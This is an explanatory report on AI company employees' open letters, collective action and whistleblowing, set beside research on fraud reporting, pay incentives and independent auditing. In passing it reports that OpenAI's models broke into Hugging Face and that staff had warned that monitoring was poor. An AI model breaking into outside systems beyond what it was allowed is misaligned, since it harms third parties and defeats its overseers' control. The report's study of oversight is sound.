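In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just removed. The board gave in within days. The employees were not asking the company to be more cautious.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge of the company so that investors could not control it. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". By the end of 20 November, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

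The threat was credible because the signers could find work elsewhere. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had promised to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Some of OpenAI's customers had also begun talking to Anthropic and other rivals. If the board had refused to reinstate Altman, it might soon have been running a company with almost no staff. The directors were at first willing to test whether employees would leave, but by 22 November they had agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat on the board.

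Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, explained the board's reasons in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had worked with others to compile about 70 pages of evidence for the board, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. However, a law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that his behavior "did not mandate removal". According to The New Yorker, the firm produced no written report, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

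If Toner's account is right, senior employees briefly served as an effective check at the start of the crisis. They saw a problem and told the board, which used its power to act. The rest of the staff then helped to reverse the board's decision.

### Why nearly everyone signed

One explanation is that employees wanted to protect an upcoming sale of their shares. The deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's removal put it at risk, and it went ahead after he returned. If that was the main motive, staff will act together to protect the share price, but a safety objection that would lower it may not get the same support. The sale can't explain every signature, because recruits in their first year had no vested equity to sell, though they too would have suffered if the company had collapsed.

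Loyalty to Altman may also have mattered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and three senior researchers resigned within hours of his removal. A chief executive can use such loyalty against a board that tries to restrain him. A well-liked head of safety might be able to use it against a chief executive, but there is no public sign that staff threatened to quit en masse when Jan Leike resigned in 2024, or when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

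A third explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. The staff letter said the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they removed Altman. It also said they "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. An internal memo had told employees the dismissal was not over "malfeasance", so they had to weigh a vague accusation against the obvious danger that their company would collapse. If this explanation is right, the board might have kept enough of the staff on its side by sharing its evidence. That could be difficult when the evidence comes from colleagues who fear exposure.

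The letter's wording supports this last explanation, but people rarely admit in an open letter that they are worried about their shares. Some may also have signed out of fear. Toner said that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they didn't support Altman, and once most names were on the list, a missing one would have stood out. Sutskever signed after staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides. The share of staff who wanted Altman back may therefore have been lower than the 97% who signed, and a secret ballot would have measured it better.

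The staff who signed the letter also had powerful allies. Investors were considering legal action against the board, and Microsoft was backing Altman. The staff might not have won so quickly if investors and executives had opposed them.

### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that did put them at odds with management. Six of them signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". It added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

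1. They would not forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
2. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

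No major developer appears to have adopted all four principles. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped non-disparagement terms, which partly satisfies the first. OpenAI did so twelve days before the letter was published, so the letter can't have prompted that change. Anthropic did so a month after the letter. The fourth principle would be the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the company's internal channels had failed.

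Some readers had expected the letter to describe the dangers. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a response from an AI safety center at Northwestern University, complained that the signers were worried about "a piece of paper they signed" when they should have been warning the public. By the signers' reasoning, that paper was what made it risky to say more. But the letter also didn't identify a specific problem for companies to fix.

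Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described how Meta, Google and Twitter had dealt with similar protests. In its account, a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then gradually cuts their funding. When some of them speak out, it disbands the team in a reorganization and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI followed a different order, disbanding Leike's Superalignment team before the letter appeared.

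### The appeal to two attorneys general

In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's planned restructuring, which would end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI needed approval from both, according to Fortune. It also had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Twelve former employees had already filed a court brief against the plan.

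In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October, the two attorneys general allowed a revised plan, in which the business became a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit and OpenAI made commitments on safety. The restructuring went ahead, but OpenAI had given up the part that the former employees most objected to.

It's hard to say how much the former employees influenced the outcome, because nonprofits, foundations and labor groups in California had also urged the state's attorney general to act. The former employees were very few compared with the 747 who signed in 2023, and they could no longer threaten to resign, but they made up for some of that weakness by taking their concern to officials who could veto the plan.

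### The letter on military use

In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War use its models on the terms the department wanted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept those terms. The signatories accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

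The signers had identified a weakness in the usual argument about racing. A company that refuses a contract achieves little if a rival accepts it. Executives may assume the worst about each other, and they have legal reasons to be careful about agreements with competitors. Employees at two rivals can at least say publicly what they don't want their companies to do, so that each company knows its competitor faces the same pressure from staff.

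The letter did not lead to a joint refusal. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department, which Altman said prohibited domestic mass surveillance. The letter may have made him more careful about the terms, but Anthropic's public dispute alone gave him enough reason to be.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of these letters, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

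The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

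On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) published in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly a quarter (267) did not give their names. It's striking that so many chose anonymity when their own chief executives or chief scientists had signed the letter, though they may simply have valued their privacy. Willison puts the total at 1,324 by early August.

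Most employees did not sign the letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Trask took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 people at OpenAI. The company had only about 4,500 employees in March, which would put its share at nearly 8%, although it was hiring quickly. Some employees who did not sign may not have heard about the letter in time, and some may have disagreed with it.

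The signers also disagreed among themselves, and at least two should not be counted as supporters of a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take.

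thezvi thought the vague wording was a strength, because it let people sign whether or not they believed the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought that it played down the danger. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with Soares's sentence but thought that the word "stop" would have cost the letter many signatures.

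### Whether the letter served the companies' image

Critics quickly accused the signers of bad faith. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Others suspected the large developers wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The AI Daily Brief listed "virtue signaling" among the complaints and said all of them had some merit.

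Some evidence supports the critics. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, and the letter let both companies look responsible without promising anything. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the break-in, according to Axios, so a company can evidently pause training on its own, at least for a while.

Signers replied that a lasting slowdown is different. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that the letter asked the government for something "that is not possible for the labs to do on their own". Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, argued that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI development, because competition rewards whoever takes the most risk. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed but partly sided with the critics. He also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

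The signers are right that no company can impose a pause on its rivals. But each company could have taken useful steps alone, such as giving outside evaluators standing access, and the signers didn't ask for any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised that access in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

However, the letter may have had more effect inside the companies than its text suggests. Schulman thought it would help create common knowledge, meaning that people would know others shared their view. Coxon signed it on the first day, six weeks before he resigned. So did Julie Steele, Andreas Kirsch and Evan Hubinger, who all spoke publicly after he left. They might have spoken anyway, but a list of more than 800 named colleagues would have shown them they weren't alone. A letter that is safe to sign can make it easier for employees to say something riskier later, even if executives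 sign it for the publicity.

### Attempts to build something permanent

An open letter commits its signers to very little after it is published. Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced a more lasting effort, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition has no public membership figure and is not publicly known to have changed any company's decision.

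Trade unions are an older way to organize. OpenAI has no recognized union. The Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union in 2025, partly because they objected to the company's military ties. A strike would let such employees withhold their work without resigning and forfeiting any unvested shares.

A union might have little influence over model safety. Under Britain's compulsory recognition procedure, an employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can refuse to discuss who may use a model or when to release it. Members would also have to agree on what they wanted, and the comments on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that even people who sign the same letter may want different things.

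### Leaving together and appealing to governments

The five main letters differed in what they would have cost the employer.

| Letter | Asked of | Signers | Cost to the employer of agreeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of Altman, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | 747 of 770 staff | Little to the business, but directors had to give up their seats | Altman returned |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | AI companies | 13 | Less control over critics and confidential information | Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms, as OpenAI already had |
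| OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | Two attorneys general | A small group, including former staff | Possibly part of a $40 billion investment | The nonprofit kept control |
| Military use, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Hundreds | Possibly a military contract | OpenAI made its own agreement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | More than 1,300 | Nothing immediate | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

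The first row seems to show that staff are strongest when they can leave together. A reader of thezvi's newsletter similarly concluded that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, citing Altman's return. But that letter also had the support of investors, several executives and Microsoft, so it doesn't show what the threat to leave would have achieved alone. A better test would be a mass threat to quit over a dangerous model, against the wishes of executives and investors, but no such case is publicly known.

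Such a threat would be harder to organize now. OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023 and has several thousand today, and many people at both OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a fortune in unvested shares by leaving. They would also need new jobs, and the employers most eager to hire them would be rival developers, which might build the same dangerous system with their help. The threat would also have to come from engineers, because a developer needs them more than it needs safety researchers to launch a model.

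The companies' support for "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 probably had more to do with its request than with its being addressed to governments. The request required nothing of them at the time and might eventually bind their rivals too. The addressee does seem to matter when the letter is compared with the 2025 criticism by Amazon's staff of their own employer's rapid AI rollout. Amazon called one of their claims, that it had abandoned its climate commitments, "categorically false" (Fortune, 2025). But the letter to the attorneys general was also addressed to government, and it asked officials to block something OpenAI badly wanted to do.

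Even a request like that doesn't persuade every company. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but The Next Web reported that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day it appeared that rival developers' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

An endorsement is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would accept a restraint its staff tried to impose. A harder test would be a letter in which engineers asked their employer to hold back a particular model and promised to stop working on it if the company refused.

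## Studies and experiments on reporting and pay outside AI

Employees in other industries have often had to choose between reporting a problem and protecting their income. Most research on how they choose covers accounting fraud and fraud against the government, because those cases leave court records. A few experiments have tested whether changing how people are paid changes what they report.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

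In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's board or management. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, while the media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American stock markets, exposed 7%.

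Employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas outsiders have to look for it, and several employees usually know about a fraud. Even so, someone other than an employee exposed the fraud first in more than four-fifths of the cases. Employees may have contributed more than this suggests, because a fraud that an employee secretly reported to a journalist would count as a media case. The data also leave out frauds that nobody exposed and those that employees persuaded their bosses to correct early.

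Money seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a person who brings a successful case can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The percentages imply only about 20 health care cases, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result considerably.

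Dyck and colleagues tested two explanations unrelated to rewards for the gap between health care and other industries, and neither accounted for it. One was that employees in regulated industries are generally more likely to speak up. The other was that health care companies have fewer layers of management, which would let staff see more of what executives do. Weak lawsuits were also less common in health care than elsewhere, so the prospect of a reward does not seem to have led to many false accusations.

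Legal protection didn't visibly increase reporting by employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder for companies to fire employees who reported accounting problems, but the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. Auditors began to expose far more frauds in the same period, which would reduce employees' share even if just as many came forward, so the drop doesn't show that the law discouraged them. Still, the researchers suggest that job protection does little for someone who fears ostracism or a stalled career, and nothing for someone whose employer goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

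### What happens to the people who report

Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, ten of them anonymously. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties because they spoke up. Several said they would not do it again. Three who settled False Claims Act suits received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years.

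*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) draws on 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. In court documents from some of these lawsuits, 897 employees who had first reported internally described their employer's response. By their accounts, the company ignored the problem in 60% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. It fired the employee in 37% of cases and harassed them in 16%. Only about a fifth of cases involved no retaliation.

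These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to sue. The figures therefore describe what happens when internal reporting fails, but they don't show how often it fails.

The same employees mostly took their concerns to people they knew. They went to a direct supervisor 38% of the time, to top management 34%, and to a hotline no more than 4%. These figures may understate hotline use, because a problem that a hotline resolves is less likely to reach court. But an AI company that sets up an anonymous hotline without training its managers may be adding a channel that few employees would choose.

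The long-term damage to whistleblowers was smaller than the 17 famous cases suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The researchers couldn't see anyone's salary, so they used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. By this measure, whistleblowers' income was about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. A manager who lost half her pay but stayed in her house would show no loss. Whistleblowers were no more likely to go bankrupt than the comparison group. The researchers also found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find another job. In just over half of these cases, the next job was at least as good as the old one.

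An AI safety researcher might find another job faster than most of these people did, because companies compete for her skills. But she could lose a lot of money even if her next salary were higher, because she would forfeit her unvested shares.

### Whether rewards bring out more cases

The health care comparison can't fully separate the effect of rewards from everything else that is different about hospitals and drug companies. Dey and colleagues found a better test in three rulings by American appeals courts. In 1994 one court limited the Justice Department's power to influence settlements in cases it had not joined, which made larger settlements more likely. In 2002 another court allowed whistleblowers to recover more than the damages they had first claimed. In 2007 a third court allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

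Each ruling applied in only some parts of the country, so it raised potential rewards only there. The researchers compared the change in lawsuits in the affected districts with the change in other districts over the same years. If lawsuits had risen equally in both, they would have concluded that the rulings made no difference.

Lawsuits rose by 6.9% more in the affected districts. The Justice Department investigated the average case there for 36.5% longer, and the share of lawsuits that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, investigations would probably have been shorter and settlements fewer. The researchers also found no fall in the share of employees who reported internally first, although critics of rewards worry that employees will skip their managers and go straight to the authorities.

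The 6.9% increase is much smaller than the gap between 14% elsewhere and 41% in health care. Both results can be right because the court rulings made an existing reward somewhat larger, whereas many employees outside health care could expect no reward. The rulings are more convincing evidence that money affects reporting, since employees did not choose where judges would raise the rewards. However, they are weaker evidence of what would happen if a government introduced rewards where none existed.

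Rewards may also prevent misconduct, because executives have more reason to fear a report. Lee, an accounting researcher, estimated in a study summarized by Chicago Booth that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC's reward program reduced it by a similar amount. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed the research in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called the evidence on reward programs "rather encouraging".

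The rewards in these studies are small compared with the wealth of some AI employees. Dey and colleagues put the average whistleblower's expected reward at about $140,000, nearly three years' pay for a typical employee of a listed American company. They multiplied an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. Maya, the hypothetical Anthropic engineer, has about $4 million in unvested options. If she had a 37% chance of being fired, she would expect to lose about $1.5 million, more than ten times that reward. With the same chance of success and the same share, the average settlement would have to be about $40 million for her to break even.

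### Stock options and silence

If cash can encourage employees to report, giving them shares might encourage them to keep quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal tested this in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), using 784 cases between 1996 and 2011 at 663 companies that shareholders had sued for false financial reporting. They compared these companies with all those in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

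The researchers measured how many options each company gave its ordinary staff, as a percentage of all its shares. Posner (2016), a lawyer who summarized the study, gives these averages:

| Group | Options granted to ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Companies without an alleged violation | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
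| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| During the violation, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the violation, where no employee did | 2.44% |

The last two averages must come from a slightly different sample or calculation, since both are lower than the 2.49% for misreporting companies as a whole. But companies where no one blew the whistle had granted 78% more options than companies where someone did.

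Misreporting companies were already generous with options before they began to misreport, and grants then rose by only about 15%. Most of the difference between them and other companies therefore can't be an attempt to buy silence about a fraud that had not yet started. Grants fell after the misreporting was discovered, which is consistent with an attempt to buy silence, but a company whose share price has just collapsed has other reasons to change how it pays people.

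Options are well suited to keeping people quiet about an inflated share price. Suppose an accountant has options to buy shares at $50, and false accounts have pushed the market price up to $60. She could make $10 a share by using them now. If exposing the fraud would cut the price to $45, she would lose that whole gain, while someone who owned ordinary shares would lose a quarter of their value. Many of Anthropic's options behave more like ordinary shares, because staff can buy at an average of $2.91 a share. A 5% fall in the share price reduces the value of such an option by only slightly more than 5%.

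Call and colleagues could not observe why anyone stayed silent, and they described their evidence as "circumstantial", according to Posner. A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees*, agreed and found the evidence "puzzling in several respects". For example, fast-growing companies may grant many options because they are short of cash, and their employees may stay silent mainly because such companies are harder to understand, rather than because of the options.

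Causation could also run from options to misconduct. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies manipulated their earnings more when they gave ordinary staff more options. They did so by changing how they ran the business, as a firm might by postponing maintenance to improve this quarter's profit. The link was weaker at closely monitored companies, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. An employee who has helped to improve the numbers in this way may not think there is anything to report.

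The form of pay may matter more than its level. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) found that financial reports tended to be better at companies that paid their accounting staff relatively well, but worse where that pay was contingent rather than fixed. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. An AI company could therefore pay its evaluators very well without giving them a large stake in the share price, though it might struggle to recruit people whom rivals would pay in shares.

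Shares can also encourage reporting, if the misconduct costs the company money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which sharing profits with employees seemed to make them more willing to report co-workers who shirked. Shirking reduces profits, so these employees gained from reporting it. Employees who own shares can gain from staying silent about a successful fraud, because it inflates the share price until someone exposes it. An unsafe launch could create either incentive, depending on whether employees expect an accident before they can sell their shares.

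Dyck and colleagues looked at companies where staff held more options than usual and found no evidence that this financial stake made employees more likely to expose fraud. However, "more than usual" meant an average of over $6,699 per employee, which is a fairly small sum. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding staff awards were worth about 15% of the company, compared with the 6% that staff held in options at the misreporting companies without a whistleblower. The findings may not apply to stakes as large as Anthropic's.

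### When many internal reports are a good sign

Lawsuits and scandals reveal only the concerns that a company failed to settle. Outsiders almost never see internal reports, but Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million of them from more than 1,000 listed American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. The data came from a firm that runs reporting systems.

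Companies with more internal whistleblowing reports faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in fines and settlements, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compared these companies to a family that has problems like any other but hears about them while they are still small, because its teenager brings them to the dinner table.

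The data cannot show that the reports caused the improvement. A well-run company may encourage its staff to speak and also avoid breaking the law. If so, a badly run company would gain little from installing a hotline. Companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, according to an account of the research published by NAVEX. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it benefits from the research.

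Even so, the result is a reason to distrust a company that reports no internal complaints. Many executives told the researchers their goal was zero reports, according to NAVEX, and a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. If an AI developer published a count of the safety concerns its staff raised, a low number could mean that its models were safe or that staff had given up reporting problems.

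### Paying the checker differently in Gujarat

The studies based on lawsuits and company records did not assign pay at random, so something else could explain each one's results. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported that a factory was breaking the limit could expect to lose that factory's business, so auditors had a reason to report low readings whatever they found. Many of the reported readings fell just under the legal limit. For one major air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit,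 while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size. One group continued under the old system. For the other group, they changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so no factory could withhold payment for a bad result.
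3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The effect was similar among auditors who worked under both systems, so it didn't depend on recruiting more honest people. The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. In terms of the four conditions, better pay rules led the people who saw the hazard to report it, and their reports changed what factories did.

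The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the first three took effect together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, since a lazy auditor could still invent a reading. The factories also had a reason to respond, because the regulator could punish the worst offenders. If it had lacked that power, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

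Auditors of American companies had similar incentives. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when the fraud came to light some other way. They found no clear evidence that these auditors made up for the loss by attracting new clients.

An evaluator employed by an AI developer depends on that company even more than an auditor depends on one client, because it pays her whole salary. Outside evaluators are less dependent, but OpenAI chose the four assessors it signed agreements with in November 2026. Under a system like the one in Gujarat, an independent body would assign the assessor and pay the fee, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. There may be too few qualified teams for random assignment to work well yet. Repeat tests would be easier to arrange, since a developer can keep an exact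 copy of the model the first team tested.

### When the conflict changes private judgment

The Gujarat auditors probably knew that many of their readings were false. But the executive in the earlier example of motivated reasoning did not know that her shares had affected her view of the evidence, so threatening to punish her for lying would not have changed that view.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested for this kind of bias in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Participants acted for either the buyer or the seller of a company and estimated its value from the same information. Their public estimates favored the side they represented, but they might only have been trying to please it. The researchers therefore also asked for private estimates and offered rewards for accuracy, so participants had no reason to keep helping their side.

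The private estimates were also biased and closely matched the public ones, which suggests that participants believed their own biased estimates. They had been on one side only briefly, with little money at stake. Professional evaluators have more training and a reputation to protect, which could make them more careful, but they also work for the same employer for years and may have far more money at stake.

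This experiment resembles an AI launch decision more closely than the fraud studies, because nobody could look up the correct answer. If an executive has concluded that an ambiguous test result is harmless, telling her to be honest will not help. It might help to have someone who owns no shares in the company interpret the result before she sees it, or to agree before the test what result would delay the launch.

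### Rewards, conscience and public approval

Many safety employees would say they speak up because they care about the harm, and some might feel insulted by an offer of money. When a payment weakens a motive people already had, economists call it crowding out. This could happen to whistleblowers if a reward made them look like what Butler and colleagues call "greedy snitches". They tested the idea in a laboratory.

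The researchers divided participants into firms of three people and a public of six. A manager could break the law to benefit everyone in the firm at the public's expense. An employee could report the manager, who would then automatically pay a penalty. In some versions reporting cost the employee money overall, and in others a reward made it profitable. Some versions also let members of the public send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers varied whether the public knew how much the manager had harmed them.

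Rewards made employees more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their wish for approval. Employees who expected the public to judge them reported more often if the public understood the harm and less often if it did not.

This is a problem for an AI evaluator because the harm she is worried about has usually not happened yet. Most people can't see it and may think she is an alarmist, as some AI employees feared. These results suggest she would be more willing to report if the company kept her name secret. But *When Employees Speak Up*, a 2026 conference paper on former employees who testify anonymously in shareholder lawsuits, notes that anonymity makes their testimony less credible. A colleague or regulator who knows her identity could vouch for her expertise without revealing her name.

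The laboratory participants played for small sums, didn't have to find a new job afterwards, and knew for certain that the manager had broken the law. In a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu, which Butler and colleagues also describe, rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between strangers who met once, but worked less well when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Colleagues at an AI company work together for years, so laboratory results may overstate what a reward would achieve there.

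The experiments do not support the fear that rewards destroy people's moral motives for reporting, at least in the short run, but they also don't show that money is necessary. Some employees report even when they lose by it, and another experiment found that altruistic people were more likely to do so. In the speaking-up inequality, these people have a high v, the value of speaking for its own sake. A reward matters more for colleagues with a lower v, who may have seen the same fault.

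### Provable fraud and forecast harm

Fraud breaks a known rule, and investigators can usually establish what happened by reading documents and tracing payments. Many concerns about AI are instead forecasts of harm from lawful conduct. An evaluator may think a model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, while an equally qualified colleague puts the chance at 0.1%.

The fraud studies deliberately exclude honest misjudgments. Dyck and colleagues removed 14 lawsuits in which a company had made an optimistic statement that turned out to be wrong, but could not have known this at the time. That was sensible in a study of fraud, but it means their results don't show how often employees expose such misjudgments.

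Even an excellent forecaster would struggle to prove that she was right. Suppose the evaluator correctly warns before each of ten launches that it has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. There is still about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them will cause one. Her managers might then conclude that she had raised ten false alarms, and take her less seriously before the eleventh launch.

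This makes rewards difficult to design. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers out of money recovered in court or through a settlement, and there is no money to recover when a warning is a forecast. A government could pay for warnings that came true, but the payment would arrive after the disaster. If it paid for every warning, people would have a reason to exaggerate. The finding that rewards did not attract baseless lawsuits depends on judges and investigators who can tell a good case from a bad one.

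Not all AI concerns are forecasts, however. Some are about facts that an outsider could check.

| Concern | Does it break a known rule? | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A safety report misstates a test result | Yes | Compare the report with the test records |
| The company skipped a test its safety framework requires | Yes, but the company wrote the rule | Ask for the results |
| Monitoring was not working during a risky test | Only if a law or policy required it | Read the system logs |
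| A model could help someone build a weapon | Only if its test results cross a set threshold | Repeat the tests, though experts may interpret them differently |
| The industry is automating AI research too quickly | Usually not | Compare forecasts, which may not settle it |

The research on fraud applies fairly well to the first two rows. An employee who reports a false statement has evidence that others can verify, and a reward or legal protection could help her much as it helps an accountant. The research applies poorly to the last row, where the main difficulty is persuading people who have seen the same evidence.

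The third row may be the most useful for staff. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in could not have proved that a break-in would follow. But an independent engineer could have checked beforehand whether the monitoring worked, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated an auditor's reading.

A safety framework can make more concerns checkable because it sets out in advance which test results require the company to act. But companies might measure only what is easy to measure. Employees might also stop reporting vague worries that later turn out to matter, so they need a way to report them without proof.

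## Employee safety reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have had formal systems for employees to report safety concerns for decades. When he left OpenAI, David Robinson urged AI developers to learn from both industries. Both industries have also had serious failures, including one at Boeing, where employees were supposed to check their own company's aircraft on behalf of the government.

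### How Boeing's employees certify its aircraft

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part itself, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judged whether designs met the FAA's standards. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

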